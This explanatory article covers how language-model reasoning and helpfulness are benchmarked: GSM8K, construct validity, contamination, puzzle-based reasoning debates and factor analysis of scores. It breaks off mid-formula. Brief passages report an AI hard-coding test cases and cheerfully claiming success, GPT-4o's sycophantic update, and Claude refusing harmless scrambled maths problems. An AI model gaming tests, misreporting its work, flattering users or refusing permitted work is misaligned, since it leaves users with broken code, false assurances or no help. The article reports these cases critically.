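# Measuring General Reasoning and Helpfulness in Language Models

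## What are skill benchmarks, general reasoning and helpfulness?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Language models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and people use them to write software, study for exams and ask about their health. Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A skill benchmark covers only one kind of task, such as school mathematics or code repair.

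Someone choosing a model usually wants to know, more broadly, whether it can reason about problems unlike those it has practised and whether it will help the person using it. These traits are usually called general reasoning and helpfulness. Nobody can observe either one directly, so every measure of them is an inference from what a model does on a particular task.

### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems, is a convenient example because it is simple and very widely used. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Hired writers made up the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the set only if the two answers matched. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and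 half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72. Every problem takes between two and eight such steps, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. They used 7,500 problems for training models and 1,000 for testing.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A tester gives the model a problem, lets it write out a solution, and compares the final number with the stored answer. The stored answer to the problem about Natalia's clips is 72, so an answer of 71 gets no credit. The score is the percentage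 of test problems with a matching answer.

Exact match is easy to apply and objective, but it ignores the working. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. They also found evidence that writing out the steps helps the model reach correct answers. When they trained a fairly small model to give the final answer without any steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A correct answer on GSM8K is therefore some evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

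### Construct validity

Multi-step mathematical reasoning is an example of a construct, an abstract trait that researchers can measure only through its effects. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the trait the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits like personality. It matters for language models because, as Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, users and policymakers care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark. They care because that ability determines whether the system can file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children.

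Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds, and a driving test makes them easy to picture.

- **Content validity** is coverage of all the important parts of the trait. A driving test that consists entirely of parking leaves out most of driving.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other tests of the same trait, as when learners who do well on the road also do well in a simulator.
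- **Discriminant validity** is a lack of agreement with tests of something else. If marks on a wordy theory paper rise and fall with reading speed, the paper is partly a reading test.
- **Predictive validity** is success in forecasting later performance: drivers with high marks should have fewer accidents over the following years.
- **Ecological validity** is resemblance to the real setting, which a drive through evening traffic has and a lap of an empty car park lacks.

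How strongly a benchmark score supports a claim depends on the claim. GSM8K problems need nothing beyond early algebra, so a high score is decent evidence that a model can do school word problems, much weaker evidence that it can do mathematics, and weaker still that it can handle a tax return. Completing a tax return involves finding the figures and working out which of them count, whereas a word problem supplies every figure the solver needs.

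### Contamination and saturation

A benchmark can also lose value after its release through contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge quantities of internet text, and the GSM8K problems and their solutions are on public websites. A model trained on a test problem may reproduce the answer from memory, and exact match scores that answer the same as one the model worked out.

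A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Leading models now get almost every GSM8K problem right, though the benchmark looked safe from saturation in 2021. That year, Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolating from their results that plain fine-tuning (further training on the GSM8K problems) would reach 80% only with a model of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is nearly 60,000 times as many as the 175 billion in their largest model. The estimate became irrelevant when researchers found better methods than plain fine-tuning.

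Near the top of the scale, small gaps mean little. Suppose one model solves 960 of the 1,000 test problems and another solves 970. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce) is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 1000 + 0.97 × 0.03 / 1000) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 percentage points. A lead of one point could easily be luck. Faulty questions add to the trouble. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors, which still allows for more bad items in the test than the ten that separate these two models.

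### What counts as general reasoning

Bean and colleagues observe that as narrow tests saturate, attention is shifting to the general-purpose abilities of models. These abilities are much harder to define. General reasoning is, roughly, the ability to work out answers across many kinds of problem, including kinds not practised. People who accept this definition can still disagree about which part of it matters most.

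On one interpretation, a model reasons generally to the extent that it does well on many different tasks, from algebra to contract law to planning a journey. This breadth is fairly easy to measure, since a tester can keep adding benchmarks, and it is close to what most buyers want. But a model that had learned many skills separately could get the same scores as a model with a single flexible ability. A tester could tell them apart only by using tasks that the benchmarks don't cover.

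That worry leads to a stricter reading, on which the real test is success on new kinds of problem. Bean and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't agree on what a term means, they should at least say what it excludes. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. GSM8K goes a little way towards meeting this standard. Its makers avoided problems built from a shared template, so the test items are more than rewordings of the training items, but they are still the same kind of problem. Solving them after training on 7,500 similar word problems shows some skill, but hardly shows that a model can handle unfamiliar problems. Novelty also depends on what a model has already seen, and outsiders can seldom inspect its training data.

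Another reading emphasizes how efficiently a system learns, and the AI researcher François Chollet has turned it into a formal definition. If two people become equally good at a new card game, one after three evenings and the other after three hundred, a test of their final skill would rate them the same, but most people would call the faster learner more intelligent. By this standard the early GSM8K results look poor. Cobbe and colleagues thought their largest model would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%, or about 750,000 word problems, far more than any child practises on. But the child also draws on years of schooling and everyday life, just as the model draws on earlier training on a large part of the internet. Measuring efficiency therefore requires deciding how much of that earlier experience to count, and the decision can affect the ranking.

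A model can do well under one of these readings and badly under another. For example, a model trained on every common office task might lead on breadth but do badly on unfamiliar tasks. That may not matter to a user who only needs help with those common tasks, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wanted help with an open research question.

### What counts as helpfulness

Helpfulness is how well a model's behaviour serves the user's needs. Much of the current discussion starts from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. They called an AI system aligned, meaning in keeping with human values, if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". In their account, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, answers concisely, and asks for details it lacks. It also redirects ill-informed requests, for example by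 suggesting another approach to someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right level of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids causing offence and refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

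In an appendix, Askell and colleagues give a more demanding definition, under which a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. On this definition, helpfulness and harmlessness are the same requirement if being harmed is never in someone's interest and withholding a benefit counts as harm. The team kept the two separate because active harm is easier to spot than a missing benefit. Candid feedback can hurt the person who asked for it, but they regard that conflict as superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all come down to that person's interests. Conflicts between people remain, as when someone wants help building a bomb to use against others. In their own experiments, they usually asked people to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers, so they collected people's choices, which may not match people's interests.

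Both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They want the model to attend to several things at once:

- the person's immediate desires, taken "neither too literally nor too liberally";
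- the final goals behind the request;
- unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the person already uses;
- the person's right to make their own decisions;
- the person's long-term wellbeing.

They add that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one, so needless refusals and piles of warnings count as failures too.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of these values cover helpfulness, though it is not listed by name. The main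 one is faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model can follow instructions too literally, or aim for immediate approval, and so fail people in situations they did not foresee. It can also decide privately what someone "really" wants and act on that guess, which is paternalistic. In OpenAI's example, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The two companies take similar positions here, though Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers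 and give little guidance in hard cases. This is also a problem for measurement, because graders will disagree about the hard cases.

### Asking, liking and needing

Askell and Carlsmith discuss a request that shows how much these things can differ. A user writes, "edit my code so the tests don't fail". Tests are short checks that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the code calculates a shop's delivery charges, and the tests cover three sample orders.

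The user literally asks for three passing tests. A model can deliver that by writing code that recognises the three sample orders and returns the expected charge for each. The user would probably be pleased at first, because the errors disappear and the model reports in a friendly message that the job is done. But the user needs code that charges the fourth customer correctly. If the model cannot find a general solution, Askell and Carlsmith want it to say so, which is less pleasant to hear but more useful. They allow an exception for a user who has said that passing the tests is the only goal, so the right response depends on the user and not only on the wording of the request.

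What users like has also differed from what they need on a large scale. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published guidelines, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's guidelines at the time prohibited this.

### Why the two traits are hard to measure in different ways

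Reasoning problems often have a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. If a word problem asks how many clips Natalia sold and the answer is 72, a script can check a model's response instantly. It is harder to tell how the model got 72, because it could have memorized the answer, used a shortcut or made a mistake that happened to give the right number. Better tests of reasoning therefore try to rule out these other ways of getting a correct answer.

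Helpfulness is difficult to measure even before testing begins, because someone has to choose what counts as a good answer. A student who wants to learn programming and a shop owner with a broken checkout page could send the same request about failing tests, but the student may need an explanation and the shop owner a repair. A user's judgement can also change over time. The shop owner may be pleased with the repair in the afternoon and furious when the wrong charges come in. Anyone measuring helpfulness has to decide whose judgement to use, how much the judge should know about the user, and how long to wait before asking.

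## Why can a high benchmark score fail to show the ability it is named after?

A benchmark's name usually describes a broader ability than its tasks test, so a model can score well without having that ability. Some of the reasons come from how researchers build the test, and others appear only once the test is popular.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common these flaws are. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out articles that didn't fit, which left 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

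Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a question in plain English. Exact matching was by far the most common way to score answers, with 81.3% of benchmarks using it at least in part and 40.7% using nothing else. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only about half the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

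These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers separately read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. Still, errors of a few percentage points would not change the overall findings.

### Ways a score can mislead

**Contamination.** Researchers usually have to rely on indirect signs that a model was trained on the test questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reports one such sign from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that has new questions every year. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. Memorisation is a plausible explanation because the 2024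 questions had been online for longer, but a contest that is easier for people isn't necessarily easier for models.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote existing problems so that the meaning changed but the answer stayed the same, and 14 models scored lower on the rewritten versions than on the originals. Scores also fell on older benchmarks outside mathematics, but not on one released in November 2025. If rewriting simply made problems harder, scores on the newer benchmark should have fallen too. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but a single recent benchmark is weak evidence.

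**Convenient items.** In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. One example they give is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. Contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well a model would handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models and can come up in work such as accounting.

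Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found this weakness even in school word problems. Of the eight small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) they examined closely, four tended to be less accurate on questions with larger numbers. This pattern disappeared when the models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that they had struggled with the calculation.

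**Answer formats.** About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a structured format, such as the data notation JSON, so they partly test whether a model can follow the format. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples they showed to Meta's Llama 3 8B but kept the questions the same, accuracy fell sharply and many answers came back empty. Multiple choice, which 40.0% of benchmarks use at least in part, can instead inflate scores. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, and ruling out one obviously wrong option raises that to a third.

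**Shortcuts.** School word problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a model might get many of them right by combining all the numbers in some plausible way, without working out which ones matter. Adding irrelevant material is a good way to catch this. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) did so with 100 problems from GSM8K, and performance collapsed in only one of the models, GPT-4o mini. You can't tell from a score on the ordinary problems which models have this weakness, because those problems contain no such distractions.

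Scoring by exact match works when the answer is a number, but not when it is advice or a summary, because two good summaries of the same article may not share a sentence. People can rate such answers, but only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings, and 17.1% used a language model as the judge. The others mostly ask questions that a script can mark, which leaves out much of what people want from an assistant.

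Automatic measures can also stay high while quality falls. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave eight models scientific tasks that take many turns, and in some runs they tampered with the data or statistical evidence. In those runs, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, but the measure of progress through the task fell by less than 4. The models kept working but reached the wrong conclusions, so checking only that each stage was complete would have missed almost all of the decline.

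**Training towards the test.** A benchmark can become less useful even if none of its questions enter the training data. Bean and colleagues point out that when a benchmark is popular, developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it, and over time those techniques come to suit that test. Outsiders can't easily document this because companies don't publish the methods they tried and dropped.

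A system can score high on a reasoning benchmark because it was trained for that one task. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) trained a network with about 800,000 parameters, very small by current standards, on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. The network solved 99.9% of the test puzzles in a very hard collection called Sudoku-Extreme, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the task, solved 68% of a sample of 50. The small network's higher score doesn't make it the better general reasoner, since it accepts only Sudoku grids. Heavy practice on the puzzles in a popular benchmark helps a general-purpose model in the same way, though to a lesser degree, and the score alone doesn't show how much practice the model had.

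### What the review recommends

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations for anyone building a benchmark:

1. Define the trait precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and score its parts separately.
2. Measure only that trait, for example by testing separately whether models can handle the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and include reworded versions.
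4. When reusing an older dataset, explain what has changed and compare results on the two.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for leaks and keeping some items private.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the trait.
8. Justify the choice of tasks and scoring, and connect them to real uses.

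The reviewers apply this list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They would add private questions and a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. They also want the benchmark's makers to explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. Some of the advice takes a lot of resources to follow, and some involves trade-offs. For example, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. The reviewers accept that few benchmarks will satisfy the whole list.

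### Changing the names and numbers

If a model solves a word problem by reasoning, it should still solve it when the names and numbers change. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark they built by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Natalia's 48 clips might become Omar's 62 stickers. The 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder variant, adding a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

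Długosz and colleagues repeated the main experiment, without the added clauses, on 20 of the original models. Their main objection was that treating all 5,000 answers as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 5,000 new questions come from only 100 originals, and a question that is hard for a model in one version will probably be hard in the other 49. When they let difficulty vary by template, the drop was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the new versions had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not grow significantly. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight.

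The other models in the reanalysis may also have been affected, because with 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail a significance test. A fall across many models is harder to dismiss than a fall in one, but larger numbers in the questions could have lowered all the scores. The results also differ between models. Microsoft's phi-2 seems to have had trouble mainly with arithmetic, whereas for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Mistral's Mathstral the reanalysis found no explanation except learned patterns. These differences are a good reason not to judge language models as a group, especially since all 20 were small and none was recent.

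GSM-Symbolic is now old enough to have its own contamination problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which used it to test Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, acknowledges that the altered questions may have been in the model's training data. One response is to generate new variants for every test, as *GSM-SEM* does.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues replaced mathematics benchmarks with four puzzles that they could make harder gradually without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's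 agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

The team mainly studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. For Claude and DeepSeek, the team also tested counterparts that answer without the long working.

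The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but neither kind solved any puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write out less of their reasoning, even though they were well short of their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The team concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

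*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes the reported collapse to the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models still got zero for failing to solve it. In Tower of Hanoi, listing every move for more than about 13 disks would exceed the limits on output length, and models sometimes stopped early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well. But he ran only a few trials, and he concedes that the collapse came well before the output limits.

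Lawsen also notes that long answers magnify small error rates. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of a flawless solution is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

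On a graph this would look like a collapse at about eight disks, although the model is equally good at every move.

Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper to drop the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argue that their main result still holds, because models began to fail at seven or eight disks and typically made their first mistake early. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 of 255. This answers the objection about output limits well, but it answers the one about small errors less well, since a solver that gets 99% of its moves right will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

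In "The Illusion of Thinking", Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The paper suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few examples. River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, which may explain part of the gap. If familiarity explains the rest, success on the Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence of general reasoning.

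The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Shojaee and colleagues want to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, and they compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand. For Lawsen, a model that can write the program has understood the puzzle, and writing out the moves is mechanical. Someone who only needs the puzzle solved would side with Lawsen. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later reported solving a Tower of Hanoi that needs over a million moves, by splitting the job into single moves, taking votes on each and discarding suspicious answers. Software around a model can therefore keep errors from accumulating, at least when people know how to divide up the task.

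### What has changed by 2026

The strongest models now cope well with changes in wording and layout. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing in the text of another problem. They nearly always told the models how to undo the change. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8%. Smaller open-weight models did much worse, with Nvidia's Nemotron 7B losing 53%. Even Gemini had some trouble with unusual layouts. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text snaked back and forth along rows, but 65% when the text snaked up and down columns.

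Models still fail on long problems, but the length at which they fail has increased. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested 2025 models on nine kinds of puzzle and found the same pattern of success followed by collapse, with the collapse coming later in stronger models such as GPT-5 Pro. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a test of logical proofs, shows the change from one generation to the next. GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest problems, while Gemini 3.1 declined only slightly, but Claude Opus 4.5 was among the lowest-scoring models.

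Progress on Sudoku has been especially quick. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, three leading models solved none of 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026. In October, three newer models solved between 44% and 68% of a sample of 50. The samples differed, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

False premises remain a serious weakness for language models. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, GPT-5.6 scored 96% on the original tasks and lost 31 points when the researchers introduced an invalid premise. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on the original tasks but lost fewer points. A buyer who compared only the original scores would pick GPT-5.6, even though invalid premises reduce its score more.

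### When a low score understates ability

Poor test design can also make a capable model look weak. In the experiment by Golikov and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, about as much as the weakest open-weight models. Most of that loss came from refusals. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model. Refusing a harmless maths problem is a failure of helpfulness, but it is very weak evidence of poor mathematical ability.

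The October tests in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* included 50 mazes, each drawn as 30 rows of 30 characters. The best models solved only 26% of them. Each model gave 16 to 18 malformed answers, almost always because a row had 29 characters. Another 14 to 21 answers connected the start to the goal, but by a longer path than necessary. The scoring required the shortest path, but the instructions specified only "a path". Accepting the longer paths would have raised every model's score by at least 28 percentage points. In the Sudoku test, 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 50 attempts ended in a technical error at the service provider and counted as unsolved. Excluding them would raise its score from 44% to 56%.

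Wrong answer keys do similar damage. For example, a model that correctly said the impossible River Crossing puzzles had no solution got no credit. Such errors are harder to spot in an ordinary question set. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 stored answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, while one that scores 99% must have given at least ten of the wrong answers and may well have memorised them.

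## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability?

Errors in one benchmark matter less when a tester combines many. A wrong answer key affects only one test, and a model that memorised one set of questions probably didn't memorise them all. Kearns argues for pooling scores because, with enough separate measurements of an ability, their faults should partly cancel out. If the models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the others, perhaps a single general ability explains all the scores, and pooling might also let researchers estimate it statistically from existing data.

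Psychologists have debated the same question about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, and he proposed that the tests all measure one underlying ability, which he called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that a single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Several analyses of language models give higher figures.

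### How closely benchmarks agree

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation between every pair in a set of about 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

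The high agreement within categories (0.79) supports convergent validity, but agreement across categories is only slightly lower (0.68), which is evidence against discriminant validity. Kearns explains that if a mathematics benchmark agrees with other mathematics benchmarks no better than with a trivia quiz, it is hard to argue that it measures mathematical ability in particular.

Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations rest on as few as five models. The range of release dates also affects the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. If a benchmark covers only a single year's models, its rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

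### Principal component analysis

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. For example, a table might have a row for each model and a column for each of three benchmarks, in mathematics, coding and law. The analyst first rescales each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1. The three columns then have a total variance of 3.

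The analyst next finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

Suppose each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7. No benchmark is special, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The plain sum of the three columns has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, because each of the three pairs counts twice. The weights divide this by 3, which leaves 2.4, and 2.4 is 80% of the total variance of 3. The same calculation fits on one line:

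(1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.8.

A model's score on this component is essentially its average across the three benchmarks. The other 20% of the variance comes from differences in models' relative strengths, such as being better at law than at coding.

For *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Even three uncorrelated benchmarks would give a share of 33%, so a published share has to be well above 1/*k* to mean much. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. Ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 give 73%, compared with 80% for three benchmarks with the same correlation.

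### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. In its simplest version, each standardised score has two parts:

score = loading × factor + specific part.

The factor is the unobserved trait, and each model has one value for it. The loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on the factor. The specific part covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, including its answer format, faulty questions and luck.

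If this hypothesis is right, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 each have a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84. The square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from the factor, so here the factor accounts for 70% and the specific parts for 30%. Principal component analysis gave 80% for the same data because it doesn't model the specific parts separately, so the first component includes some of their variance. Kearns points out that using components as estimates of ability means assuming that quirks of wording and format have no effect on scores.

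An analyst can also include several factors, but must decide how many. One common method, parallel analysis, shuffles each column of the table separately to break the relationships between columns, and keeps only the factors larger than those in the shuffled data. An older rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. The two methods can give different numbers of factors, especially in small samples.

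### One factor, three or eight

The first studies of language models reached different answers. Kearns reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The statistical fit was below the usual standard, as they had expected with so few models. The factors also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

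In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591 by removing redundant ones. They tried to group the tests according to a theory of human intelligence, with separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the data didn't fit. The data did fit a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Krakauer reports that they interpreted the general factor as achievement, similar to the knowledge a person accumulates, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. If they are right, the factor reflects a model's breadth of knowledge more than its ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

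In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor in a more recent sample of 156 models tested on 10 popular benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support a second factor. The researchers regard this as a limitation of current testing because it suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

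Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. Their tasks were more varied, and included summarising, conversation and tests of social bias as well as exam questions. They chose the number of factors using the older rule described above and a target of explaining 85% of the variance, a method that tends to keep more factors. They don't claim that eight is the correct number, but the factors were fairly stable, and all eight reappeared when the team left out a random 30% of the models.

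The names of such factors need more caution than the numbers. Maimon and colleagues had two language models suggest a label for each factor after reading summaries of its main tasks. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, loads on factors called "Specialized Domain-Knowledge QA" (0.46) and "Faithful Summarization & Quantitative Precision" (0.39), though readers would not expect to find arithmetic under either label. GSM8K is not among the main tasks on the factor named for graduate-level reasoning. Its two loadings together account for only about 36% of the variance in its scores.

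Maimon and colleagues found that a plain average of task scores matched users' preferences better than an average of their eight factor scores did. Across 13 models, the plain average had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with ratings based on users' votes, compared with 0.73 for the factor average. The factors were more helpful for reducing the number of tasks needed to evaluate a new model. In 19 of 20 trials, twelve well-chosen tasks were enough to reconstruct a new model's results on all 44 with little error, which is possible only because the tasks overlap so much.

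### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to scores on a large collection of newer benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark. A model's score on this component is therefore close to an overall average.

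The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of multi-step computer tasks, such as simulated office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst attributed this pattern to Claude. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

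This pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding and computer work, so it is probably more than noise. But much of the table was empty, because few models are tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which can make the table look more orderly than the missing results would have.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the strong first dimension as the basis of a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index makes it possible to compare old and new models, which have rarely been run on the same benchmarks. It draws on item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare pupils who sit different exams. The theory places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on the same scale. The index treats models as the test-takers and whole benchmarks, rather than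 individual questions, as the test items.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>).

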